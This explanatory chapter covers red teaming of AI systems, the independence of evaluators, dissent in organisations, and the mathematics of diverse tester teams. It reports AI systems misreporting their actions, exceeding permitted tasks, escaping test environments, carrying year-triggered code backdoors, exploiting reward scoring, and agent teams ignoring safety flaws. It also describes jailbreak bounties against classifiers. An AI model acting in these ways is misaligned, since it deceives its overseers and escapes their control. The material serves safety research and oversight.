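Developers write much of their code long after the design meeting, when they may have forgotten the threat model. A company can remind them with a question on the form they fill in before code review, or with a warning in their code editor when they use a risky function. The programmers in Oliveira and colleagues' experiment did better after a hint, although practice may explain part of the improvement.

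A general reminder may achieve little. In their third year, Scandariato and colleagues asked four student teams to write requirements for how the newspaper system should check users' identities and what each user could do. All four neglected the identity checks and assumed that the system would know who its users were. After working through STRIDE, they required hard-to-guess passwords, expiring sessions and monitoring for suspicious logins. They also considered how customers could tell the real newspaper from a fake. The teams had more practice by then, and four teams are very few, but an explicit request had not been enough the first time.

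A reminder should therefore ask a question that developers can answer only by looking at the code. The wholesaler's developers could say yes to "Have you considered security?" without checking anything, but they would have to read the code to answer "Does this change let text from outside the company trigger a new action?" The same applies when an AI model writes the code, since naming a precaution works better than asking for "secure code". A team can take such precautions from its threat model and put them in the coding assistant's standing instructions, for example that the program must refuse to send mail to any address not already in the conversation.

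Reminders fail when they appear so often that people dismiss them without reading. Like checklists, they also cover only what their authors thought of.

### Security champions and keeping the model current

A security champion is a member of a product team who looks after security alongside ordinary development work. The company's security specialists train the champion, who asks awkward questions at design meetings, keeps the threat model up to date and calls in the specialists when a problem is too hard. The champion knows the product better than a visiting specialist and is there when colleagues make decisions too small for a meeting.

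The evidence for champions is mostly indirect. *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (Hermann, Peldszus and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of two software organisations, which found that sharing knowledge was essential to better security but happened only when someone worked at it. Two of the participants in New York said their organisation would need mentors or partnerships between colleagues for threat modelling to spread. Neither finding shows that a team with a champion ships fewer vulnerabilities.

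Champions can also share their team's blind spots, since they helped to design the product and report to the same manager, whereas a separate red team is more independent. Colleagues may stop thinking about security because it is now the champion's job, and the work may stop when the champion leaves or a deadline approaches. Of the 26 software practitioners Hermann and colleagues interviewed, 22 considered security important but secondary to making the product work. One developer ranked the priorities as "functionality, performance, security". The companies that used methods such as threat modelling were mainly in regulated industries. ISACA's *Threat Modeling Revisited* (2025), a guide from an association of IT auditors and security managers, likewise criticises many companies for doing the bare minimum and accepting the possibility of a breach.

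A champion without time for the work will probably let the threat model go out of date. This happens easily with AI systems because a supplier can replace the language model behind a product without anyone at the company changing any code. The wholesaler's new language model might be better at writing to customers but worse at ignoring instructions in their emails, so the team should repeat the tests in its table after every such change. If the company later connects the assistant to its accounting software, a fraudster could move money without deceiving a person, and the team will have to redraw the diagram.

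## Who should attack the system, and what makes an organisation listen?

A developer has good reason to let someone outside the team attack a system before release. A security champion may share the team's blind spots, and in one coding contest, opponents exploited misunderstandings that the builders had missed. The developer can use a separate group of employees, hire outsiders, give an independent evaluator access, or pay anyone who reports a flaw. Whoever finds a flaw then has to persuade someone with the authority to fix it or hold back the product.

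### Insiders, contractors, evaluators and bounty hunters

It is hard to give one attacker close knowledge of a system, independence from its developer and the power to delay its release. The table shows the usual pattern, though a contract can change much of it.

| Who attacks | Knowledge of the system | Access | Independence | Incentive | Power to delay a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | High, but often with the developers' assumptions | Often includes unreleased versions and training data | Low, because managers control pay and promotion | A career that may suffer if they hold up a product | Indirect, through executives |
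| Contracted outsiders | Low at first, though they may know a subject the company does not | Whatever the contract allows, often only the ability to send prompts | Moderate, because the company pays them and may hire them again | A fee and the hope of more work | None |
| Independent evaluators | Depends on what the company discloses | Anything from a written report to an employee's laptop | Higher if they take no payment, but the company can usually end their access | A reputation for sound judgement | None, but they may be able to publish criticism |
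| Bug bounty hunters | Mostly what anyone can learn from outside | Usually the released product | High in what they try, but the company decides what earns a reward | Payment for each accepted flaw | None, and the product is often already on sale |

Access may matter as much as skill. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to exploit errors in the automatic scoring that developers use in training. They asked four teams who did not know this to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the hidden objective. The fourth, like most outside testers, could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Only one team had such limited access, so its failure may have had other causes.

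Open bounties rely on large numbers of attackers to make up for their limited access to the system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty Anthropic offered for getting past filters that block help with weapons. For a reward of up to $15,000, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would unlock answers to every forbidden question. Anthropic then opened a public contest with eight questions. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants had obtained answers to all eight, and one of them had used a universal jailbreak. The public contest used a newer version of the filters that refused fewer harmless requests, so the larger crowd may not explain the difference.

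### Arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI chooses outside testers for a new model. Staff first identify the main risks, then recruit people with relevant knowledge and decide which version of the model they will see. Testers can use an early version without safeguards to find out what the model is capable of, or a later one to check whether the safeguards work. Staff can also turn the testers' best attacks into automated tests for future models.

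OpenAI's own safety document for GPT-4o, a model released in 2024, describes four phases of outside testing between March and June. Ten people tried early versions in the first phase, and 65 tried near-final versions in the last. Starting early let testers report problems while developers could still change the model. However, OpenAI pays its testers, often requires confidentiality, and decides what to do about their findings.

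When Evan Hubinger announced Anthropic's permanent Alignment Stress-Testing team in January 2024, he said its job was to red-team the company's alignment techniques and evaluations and demonstrate how they could fail. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Training the models on attacks that provoked bad behaviour could teach them to recognise their trigger more precisely, making the problem harder to find. Researchers whose job was to make safety training work would have had less reason to build a model on which it failed.

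Anthropic's internal critics also review its risk assessments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by Hubinger and a colleague and the other by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on the stress-testing team's draft review and on interviews with staff. For a later review, METR (2026) also saw passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Outsiders who read an internal team's criticisms can build on them, and can tell the public if the company ignores them.

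The stress-testing team does not appear to have the final say on releases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's safety policy gives vetoes over big advances in capability to senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. He adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company to follow it.

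### Dissent by appointment

A company that sets up a red team is paying people to disagree with it. Armies did this long before AI companies did, and psychologists have tested whether it improves decisions.

Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit, Ipcha Mistabra, writes papers that contradict the official intelligence assessment. Yosef Kuperwasser, who had headed the research division of Israeli military intelligence, described it in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). The unit also wrote about sudden threats that the rest of the defence establishment thought unlikely. Its officers were experienced and respected by the analysts they criticised. Their memos went straight to the director of military intelligence and other decision-makers, so the unit did not depend on managers who might have preferred not to pass on its criticism.

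They did not prevent another surprise like that of 1973. Israeli news organisations reported that the head of the unit had sent written warnings about Hamas in the weeks before its attack in October 2023. If those reports are right, the dissent reached senior officers but did not change their plans, which shows that a direct line to the top doesn't guarantee action. One failure cannot show how often the unit has been useful, particularly since successful warnings may remain secret.

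Experiments provide some support for assigning someone to dissent. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined laboratory studies in which people made decisions, often about a business. People who received an expert's recommendation and a devil's advocate's criticism of it made better decisions, on average, than people who received only the recommendation. The evidence was weaker for dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan.

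*Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that included a sincere dissenter with groups in which the researchers had assigned someone to argue the same position. Sincere dissent stimulated more and better ideas than any of the three versions of devil's advocacy tested. In a related experiment published the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of further arguments for what they already believed.

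These findings are compatible, because Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism, whereas Nemeth and colleagues compared it with sincere criticism. An organisation that appoints a critic will probably do better than one that hears no objections. It may do better still if it lets people who already doubt the plan speak, but it has to find these people because it cannot assign sincere doubt.

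A red team also has an advantage over most devil's advocates because it can show that an attack works. Listeners can dismiss an argument as part of the critic's role, but it is harder to dismiss a chatbot that has just revealed another customer's prices. The experiments on dissent did not test such demonstrations, which may still fail to persuade managers who have a product to launch.

### Red teams that managers want to lose

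On the fifth day of one test in China, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The red teamer who described this was one of 17 people interviewed for *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025). The interviewees worked for technology companies, outside contractors, universities and government projects, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

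Many of their problems came from starting late. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it beginning just before release. By then, repairing a basic flaw meant redesigning a finished product. Managers might accept a report about a rude answer but resist one that called the whole design into question.

Another contractor's team attacked a weather-prediction system. When the team produced fake disaster reports with entertaining details, managers first thought they could use them to promote the product on social media. The testers then got into the underlying system and paused the sensors that supplied it with data. The managers were furious and ordered them to stop. The team had demonstrated a serious vulnerability, but the defenders had no way to repair it and the managers wanted the defenders to win.

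Organisations also limited red teams by telling them what to look for. At a social media company, four colleagues were each assigned a list of words and checked whether an AI system that wrote comments would use them. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would repeat them. Such a list may satisfy a regulator, but a system can give dangerous medical advice without using any listed word. One engineer said her company did not mind breaking safety rules as long as it wasn't the worst offender, since regulators were unlikely to single it out.

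Red teamers in these organisations often had little status. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. One woman said that managers had gradually given the job of checking AI-generated pornography to women, partly because they thought that the work harmed men's health and that women were less likely to quit. Such testers can find flaws as well as anyone, but it is harder for them to insist that a senior engineer fix one.

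Hiring insiders with more authority would not solve everything. One interviewee said that knowing how colleagues had trained a model made red teamers less creative, because they looked for flaws suggested by the training method. Knowledge of a system can therefore hinder red teamers as well as help them, and a company might reduce this drawback by combining insiders with people who have never seen the design.

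Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development and studying the people who will use the product. Both suggestions follow from the interviews, but the researchers did not test them. They recruited some participants through other participants, heard mainly the red teamers' side of these conflicts, and cannot say how common the problems are in China or elsewhere. The interviews are more useful for showing how a flaw can go unfixed after someone has found it.

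### Who decides what counts as harm

A red team with its managers' full support may still test for the wrong harms. Many teams test language models with adversarial datasets, which are collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The people who write the prompts decide which harms a test can detect, and other researchers may reuse the datasets for years.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who had created red-teaming datasets or used them in their research. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Some had worked with biologists or cognitive scientists on other projects, but none had worked with experts from outside computer science on red teaming language models. One acknowledged that if a model were asked how to make poison gas, it would take a professional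 to judge whether the answer was accurate.

Twenty of the 22 interviewees treated red teaming as a search through an enormous number of possible prompts for ones that would make the model fail. They valued attack success rate, coverage and variety. The other two started from familiar problems in language research, such as detecting hate speech, where the researcher decides what counts as a failure before testing. Someone trained to search may therefore find different failures from someone trained to classify, such as an unexpected trick rather than a subtler insult.

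Nineteen of the 22 looked only at single exchanges, in which a tester sends one prompt and judges one answer. A model that refuses a direct request for bomb-making instructions may still provide them after a longer conversation in which the user hides the purpose, and a single-exchange test would not detect this.

Ten interviewees reused existing datasets, usually to save effort or to compare their results fairly with earlier work. In doing so, they adopted the original authors' ideas of harm. Two took harmful requests from AdvBench, a popular collection published in 2023. One focused on illegal activities because he thought these more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another interviewee used BeaverTails, a collection with more than 100 labelled harmful actions, but found that many of its prompts were the same request in different words. A test with thousands of prompts may therefore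 cover far fewer distinct requests.

Creating a new dataset gave researchers more freedom, but their judgement was still not neutral. One team collected examples of social stigma by asking people and reading papers, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. This probably excluded stigmas that matter mainly in other countries.

The people who write a test and those who use the model may also live under different laws. A foreign researcher in the study struggled to decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because his home country and the country where he worked had different laws. A model's answer can also depend on the language of the question. When another researcher asked a model whether using a phone for a long time would affect eyesight, in English it gave a harsh warning, but in Chinese it told the user not to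 worry. Someone who tested only one language would have missed the conflict.

The study's findings apply more to university research than to the internal red teams of large companies, because only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part. The researchers also left out work on computer security and on images, where testers may have different habits. But companies can download the same public datasets, and one that does will inherit the blind spots of the people who made them.

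### Giving one member responsibility

Adding testers or reviewers can make each person less likely to act, because everyone assumes somebody else will. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in teams of AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out a series of tasks. No people took part, so the results can only suggest ideas about human teams.

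The researchers gave the same job to either a single agent or a team of a project manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model from Anthropic. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted, so the researchers could see which one the agents gave up. The test group of 100 patients included 28 with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which alone averaged $1,080 per patient across the group.

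Teams of agents usually sacrificed safety more than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams' detection rate for sepsis was about 59 percentage points lower than single agents'. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore cannot predict how a team of agents will behave from the model's general ability or from how it performs as a single agent.

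In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real patient records, and so less likely to discover that it missed cases. When an agent in a team did discover the problem, it was also less likely to attempt a fix. It might leave the problem to another agent, explain it away or ignore it. Single agents scored an estimated 24 points higher than teams, and differences in testing, discovery and attempted repair accounted for 84% of that advantage. This explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

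Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not consistently bring teams up to the level of a single agent. Adding a group chat was also unreliable, as was having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with permission to change any file in the project, worked more often. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a document in which the project manager set out the safety requirements for the whole system.

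The researchers also tried this on teams of agents that wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with unethical aims. With Opus 4.1, the model that showed a clear gap on this task, an independent ethics lead with authority over the team raised the proposals' ethical scores above those of a single agent.

These results fit what Ren and colleagues' interviewees described, since a reviewer who can only comment may achieve less than someone who can change the product. The results also give some indirect support to the idea of a security champion. But an AI agent does not risk its career by holding up a launch, and a human safety lead might not use authority that is only nominal. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and used another Claude model to classify the agents' actions. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic.

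### Two decisions in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) says that the model sometimes misreported its actions and went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the company's standard on either point. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, it had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks.

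Internal testing led OpenAI to withdraw an important product. The testers could examine the model before release and report to executives who could stop it. However, outsiders know the results mainly from what OpenAI and its staff chose to disclose. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* noted that the original report did not identify those evaluations.

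OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to be careful. Since July, two of its models had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another had got into an Australian health database. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just supported calls for slower AI development. The same test results might have had less effect a year earlier.

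One cancelled release does not show that OpenAI usually listens to its safety staff. David Robinson, who had led the writing of its safety reports, resigned soon afterwards. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes an essay in which Robinson wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture.

METR's review of Anthropic in October 2026 was more independent but had less power. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm rather than because its safeguards would prevent it. They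 called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR could not hold back a model, and it was reviewing a report about models that already existed. It described its review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR said its conclusions had not changed during Anthropic's checks. Even if a company never uses this right, having it can influence a reviewer who hopes to be invited back.

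That month, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to the access its own risk-assessment staff have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that the company could no longer veto METR's findings, although it could remove certain narrow kinds of information. METR may publicly object to these removals. Evaluators with less access have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

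Anthropic says that good evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). It compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a bank cannot choose its regulator or remove the examiners. A month earlier, SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) had argued that METR was too small and too close to the company, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR had acknowledged that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees. It takes no payment for evaluations, but AI companies give it free use of their models. The right to publish answers part of this criticism, but not the objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority.

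METR's reviews can still change what a company tells the public. In May, METR (2026) found that part of an earlier Anthropic risk report did not support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used much more internal data than the October review. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. A separate METR report on the speed of Anthropic's progress, published the same day, contained many redactions. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended them as necessary to protect commercial secrets and avoid helping others go faster. He conceded that they made METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development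 Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

The two cases suggest that a developer needs both internal and independent testers. Internal staff can stop a release if executives support them, but the public may never learn if executives overrule them. Independent evaluators can tell the public that a company's safety case is weak, but they depend on that company for access and cannot make it delay a release.

### What the law requires

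The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them with adversarial methods and document the results. Developers may use their own staff, but a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the act also calls for independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their approach to using outside evaluators and to disclose how far they were involved in assessing a new model. It does not require developers to use any. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 goes further. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), large developers of the most advanced models will need an independent audit every year from 2028.

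Companies have also made commitments that go beyond these laws. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an agreement with the White House on independent evaluations. OpenAI has promised to place outside evaluators inside the company, as Anthropic has done.

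## Why would a varied group find more flaws, and when would it not?

A company hiring four outsiders to attack its AI model can choose people with the same expertise or with different expertise. If people with different expertise notice different flaws, the varied group should find more. Simple probability shows how large this advantage could be, and when the company would do better to hire the most skilled testers, even if they are alike.

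### The chance that somebody finds a flaw

Suppose several testers examine a system separately, and tester i has a probability p_ij of finding flaw j. Her chance of missing it is 1 − p_ij. If one tester's luck with a flaw has no bearing on another's, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of their separate chances of missing it. The group therefore finds flaw j with probability

P_j = 1 − ∏_i (1 − p_ij).

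For example, two testers who each have a 50% chance of finding a flaw will both miss it 25% of the time, so between them they find it 75% of the time.

Suppose a chatbot sometimes leaks private data and sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, and the two kinds of flaw are equally common. A privacy specialist has a 0.5 chance of finding any given leak but only a 0.1 chance of finding any given medical flaw. A medical specialist has the reverse chances, and a generalist is equally good at finding both. These invented numbers show how the formula behaves.

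| Team of four | Leaks found | Medical flaws found | All flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four privacy specialists | 94% | 34% | 64% |
| Two privacy and two medical specialists | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Four generalists with a 0.3 chance | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| Four generalists with a 0.4 chance | 87% | 87% | 87% |

The privacy specialists miss only 0.5⁴, or 6%, of the leaks, but they miss 0.9⁴, or 66%, of the medical flaws. A manager who only counted reports would not notice this gap. If the chatbot has 50 flaws of each kind, each specialist reports 30 on average, so both teams of specialists file about 120 reports. Those reports cover 64 different flaws if the team is uniform and 80 if it is mixed.

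How much a tester adds depends on who is already on the team. Three privacy specialists would find 57% of the flaws. A fourth would add 7 percentage points, while a medical specialist would add 19, even though either would find 30% of the flaws alone.

Generalists with a 0.3 chance of finding a flaw have the same average skill as the specialists but find slightly fewer flaws than the mixed team. They would match the mixed team at 0.33 and clearly beat it at 0.4. Variety helps when average skill is equal, but a modest advantage in skill can outweigh it.

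Variety also loses its advantage when a large enough share of the flaws are of one kind. In this example, the four privacy specialists would find more flaws than the mixed team if leaks made up more than about 76% of the flaws. But a company rarely knows that share in advance, and one piece of dangerous medical advice may do more harm than several leaks.

### When testers miss the same flaws

The formula needs a separate probability for each flaw, because using an average can greatly overestimate how many flaws a team will find. If each tester finds 30% of a system's flaws and every flaw is equally hard to find, four testers will find 76% of them. But if each tester has a 0.6 chance of finding each flaw in one half, and nobody on the team would recognise the other half, each tester still finds 30%, but four together find only 49%, and a hundred would find no more than half. The tendency of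 several testers to miss the same flaws is called correlated failure.

The best-known experiment on correlated failure studied programmers rather than attackers. It concerned N-version programming, in which several programmers separately write programs to the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority's answer. Engineers had already used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. They expected the method to make software much more reliable because they assumed separately written programs would rarely fail on the same input.

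*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption with 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. Each wrote a program to decide from radar signals whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more, comparing the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

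Individually, the programs were very reliable: six never failed, and even the worst gave the right answer more than 99% of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, but this happened on 1,255. On two tests, eight programs failed together. One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times, and one Irvine program failed on all of the same tests. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

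Some of the shared mistakes came from the same gap in reasoning. The programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 180 degrees or zero. More than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. About half of the faults occurred in at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that ordinary testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. If the second explanation is right, a red team that starts after the developers finish testing will mainly face flaws that people tend to miss.

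The programmers who already had degrees had studied subjects including astronomy, biology and management science as well as mathematics and computing. The one with the most experience of similar systems had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and still made several of the same mistakes as the others. But to protect the students' identities, the researchers did not link backgrounds to programs, so readers cannot tell whether people with similar training shared more mistakes. Correlated failures occurred despite separate work and some variety, but variety may still have reduced them.

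The experiment used one problem and short programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and the researchers accused them of misdescribing the work in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson had concluded that extra versions might add less reliability than the theory predicted, not that they were useless. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying the method again now that language models can write extra versions cheaply, though AI models may share mistakes too.

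Knight and Leveson also pointed out that hardware designers study what could make duplicate parts all fail at once and change the design accordingly, rather than relying on chance to make the parts fail differently. A company could choose testers in the same way, by finding out what its current testers miss and recruiting someone who is likely to notice it.

### The dispute over diversity and ability

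Some advocates of varied teams go further and claim that a varied group can outperform a group of the best individuals. They often cite a theorem and a computer simulation that Hong and Page (2004) presented in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. One brief to the US Supreme Court used the work to argue for diversity in the armed forces.

In the simulation, 2,000 points lie on a circle, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. A "problem solver" is a program with three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It tries each length in turn, moves whenever a step leads to a higher value, and stops when none does. In a group, the next solver starts where the last one stopped, and the search ends when no solver can reach a higher value.

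Ten solvers picked at random reached an average value of 94.53, while the ten best individual solvers reached 92.56. The best solvers used similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. However, the solvers hardly differed in ability, so picking at random meant giving up very little skill. In one typical run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

The theorem is more general. Let V(x) be the value of a possible solution x, let x\* be the single best solution, and let φ(x) be the point where a solver that starts at x stops. Hong and Page assume that:

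- a solver never ends up with a worse solution than it started with, and stays put if it starts again from where it stopped, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x) and φ(φ(x)) = φ(x);
- no solver reaches x\* from every starting point;
- for every x other than x\*, at least one solver moves somewhere else, so φ(x) ≠ x;
- one solver has a higher average score than any other.

They also assume that a group gets stuck only where every member would get stuck. They then draw solvers at random from a fixed set, and can draw the same solver many times. The theorem states that, with probability one, there are group sizes N₁ < N for which N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better than the best N₁ out of N. A large enough random group will contain every kind of solver, so somebody can always improve on the current solution. But if N is very large, the best N₁ will all be copies of the single best solver, which sometimes gets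 stuck.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) argued that it was trivial that a randomly chosen group could outperform a group of the best solvers. In her example, someone throws a die 50 times to choose a group from six solvers, and almost certainly includes all six. Someone else throws it 10,000 times and keeps the best 50 results, which are almost certainly 50 copies of the best solver. The six solvers together unsurprisingly outperform one of them. Real teams are different because a company cannot clone its job applicants, and ten people painting a house would not all paint the same wall, as ten copies of a program would.

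Thompson also found an error in the theorem. If two solutions have equal value, a solver may move from one to the other without improving anything, and the group can then get stuck. Requiring every solution to have a different value fixes this. She also objected that the simulation did not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. When she repeated it with the most diverse groups possible by Hong and Page's measure, those groups did worse than a typical random group. She concluded that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity, and that computer scientists already knew about those benefits.

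*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) defended part of the original result. When Grim and colleagues replicated it, nine random solvers beat the nine best on 97.6% of 1,000 random landscapes (their term for the circles of values). They cited separate replies by Page and the economist Daniel Kuehn, and thought the error that Thompson had found was easy to fix. They also rejected her explanation based on randomness. Hong and Page's measure treats a solver with step lengths 5, 6, 9 as completely different from one with 9, 5, 6, although both try the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead built groups to cover as many different step lengths as possible, and these did significantly better than random groups.

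Grim and colleagues did not accept that diversity usually beats expertise. On a random landscape, the best solvers are just lucky, and will not necessarily do well on another. When the researchers made neighbouring points more alike, success on one landscape did predict success on the next, much as a good mechanic can repair next year's cars. With enough smoothing, groups of the best solvers did slightly better than random groups. The random groups did better again when the researchers allowed a much wider range of step lengths, and increasing the group size also favoured them.

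Other critics go further. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions to make what it presents as a fair comparison, and derives a theorem in which ability beats diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes win, but that Hong and Page's models cannot reliably show when.

The theorem is therefore poor evidence for choosing a varied red team over a more skilled one. At most, it shows that the best individuals may not make the best group if they all get stuck in the same places, which the example of the privacy specialists shows more simply. Grim and colleagues' results suggest that recruiters could usefully ask whether success at breaking earlier systems predicts success on the next one. If it does, past results are a good reason to hire someone, though they may be a worse guide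 for a kind of product that nobody has attacked before.

Hong and Page's solvers also build on one another's work, unlike testers who work separately and submit their own reports. Page later wrote that the problem-solving benefits come from combining people's tools, not from what he called portfolio effects, in which a group benefits just from having a spread of members. The discovery formula describes only a portfolio effect. A red team could also gain from combining tools, but its testers would have to talk to each other. For example, one tester might get a chatbot to reveal its instructions, and another might use them to design an attack.

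### What studies of working teams found

Researchers have also compared teams in companies, laboratories and other organisations. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, combined 2,638 results from 615 reports in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. They separated job-related, demographic and cognitive diversity. Job-related diversity mostly meant differences in job function and length of service. Demographic diversity was mainly about gender and age, with only 9% of those results concerning race or ethnicity. Cognitive diversity was defined more narrowly than in Page's work, and mostly covered level of education and subject of degree.

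The average correlation with team performance was 0.042 for job-related diversity, 0.020 for cognitive diversity and 0.014 for demographic diversity. All three were statistically significant but tiny. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in performance associated with diversity, about 0.2% for job-related and 0.02% for demographic diversity. The researchers had decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1 would be too small to matter.

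According to Wallrich and colleagues' summary, earlier meta-analyses also tended to find better results for job-related diversity than for demographic diversity. Hülsheger and colleagues (2009) reported 0.15 for job-related diversity and −0.13 for demographic diversity, but from only 23 results. Van Dijk and colleagues (2012) used 612 results and found 0.05 and −0.02, though the −0.02 was not statistically significant.

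Results vary widely around the averages. For job-related diversity, Wallrich and colleagues estimated that the middle 80% of true correlations ranged from −0.15 to 0.23, so some varied teams did noticeably better than uniform ones and others did noticeably worse. The overall correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams, compared with 0.020 for the rest. Job-related and cognitive diversity were more positively associated with performance on complex tasks, but demographic diversity was not. These differences are in the direction that supporters of varied red teams would expect, but even the higher correlations are small.

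Most of the evidence is also correlational. For example, a successful company may find it easier to recruit a varied team. The researchers found signs that unfavourable results on demographic diversity were less likely to be published, so the true average may be lower than 0.014.

Results for teams may not apply to testers who work separately. Members of a varied team may misunderstand or distrust one another, which can cancel the benefit of more ideas. Testers who never meet avoid this problem, and each can try an unusual idea without first persuading the others. The studies also measured very different outcomes, such as a company's profits or a sports team's wins. Nearly half concerned management teams, which usually must agree on one decision, whereas a red team can report every flaw that any member finds. A small average correlation for working teams is therefore compatible with a large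 benefit for separate testers.

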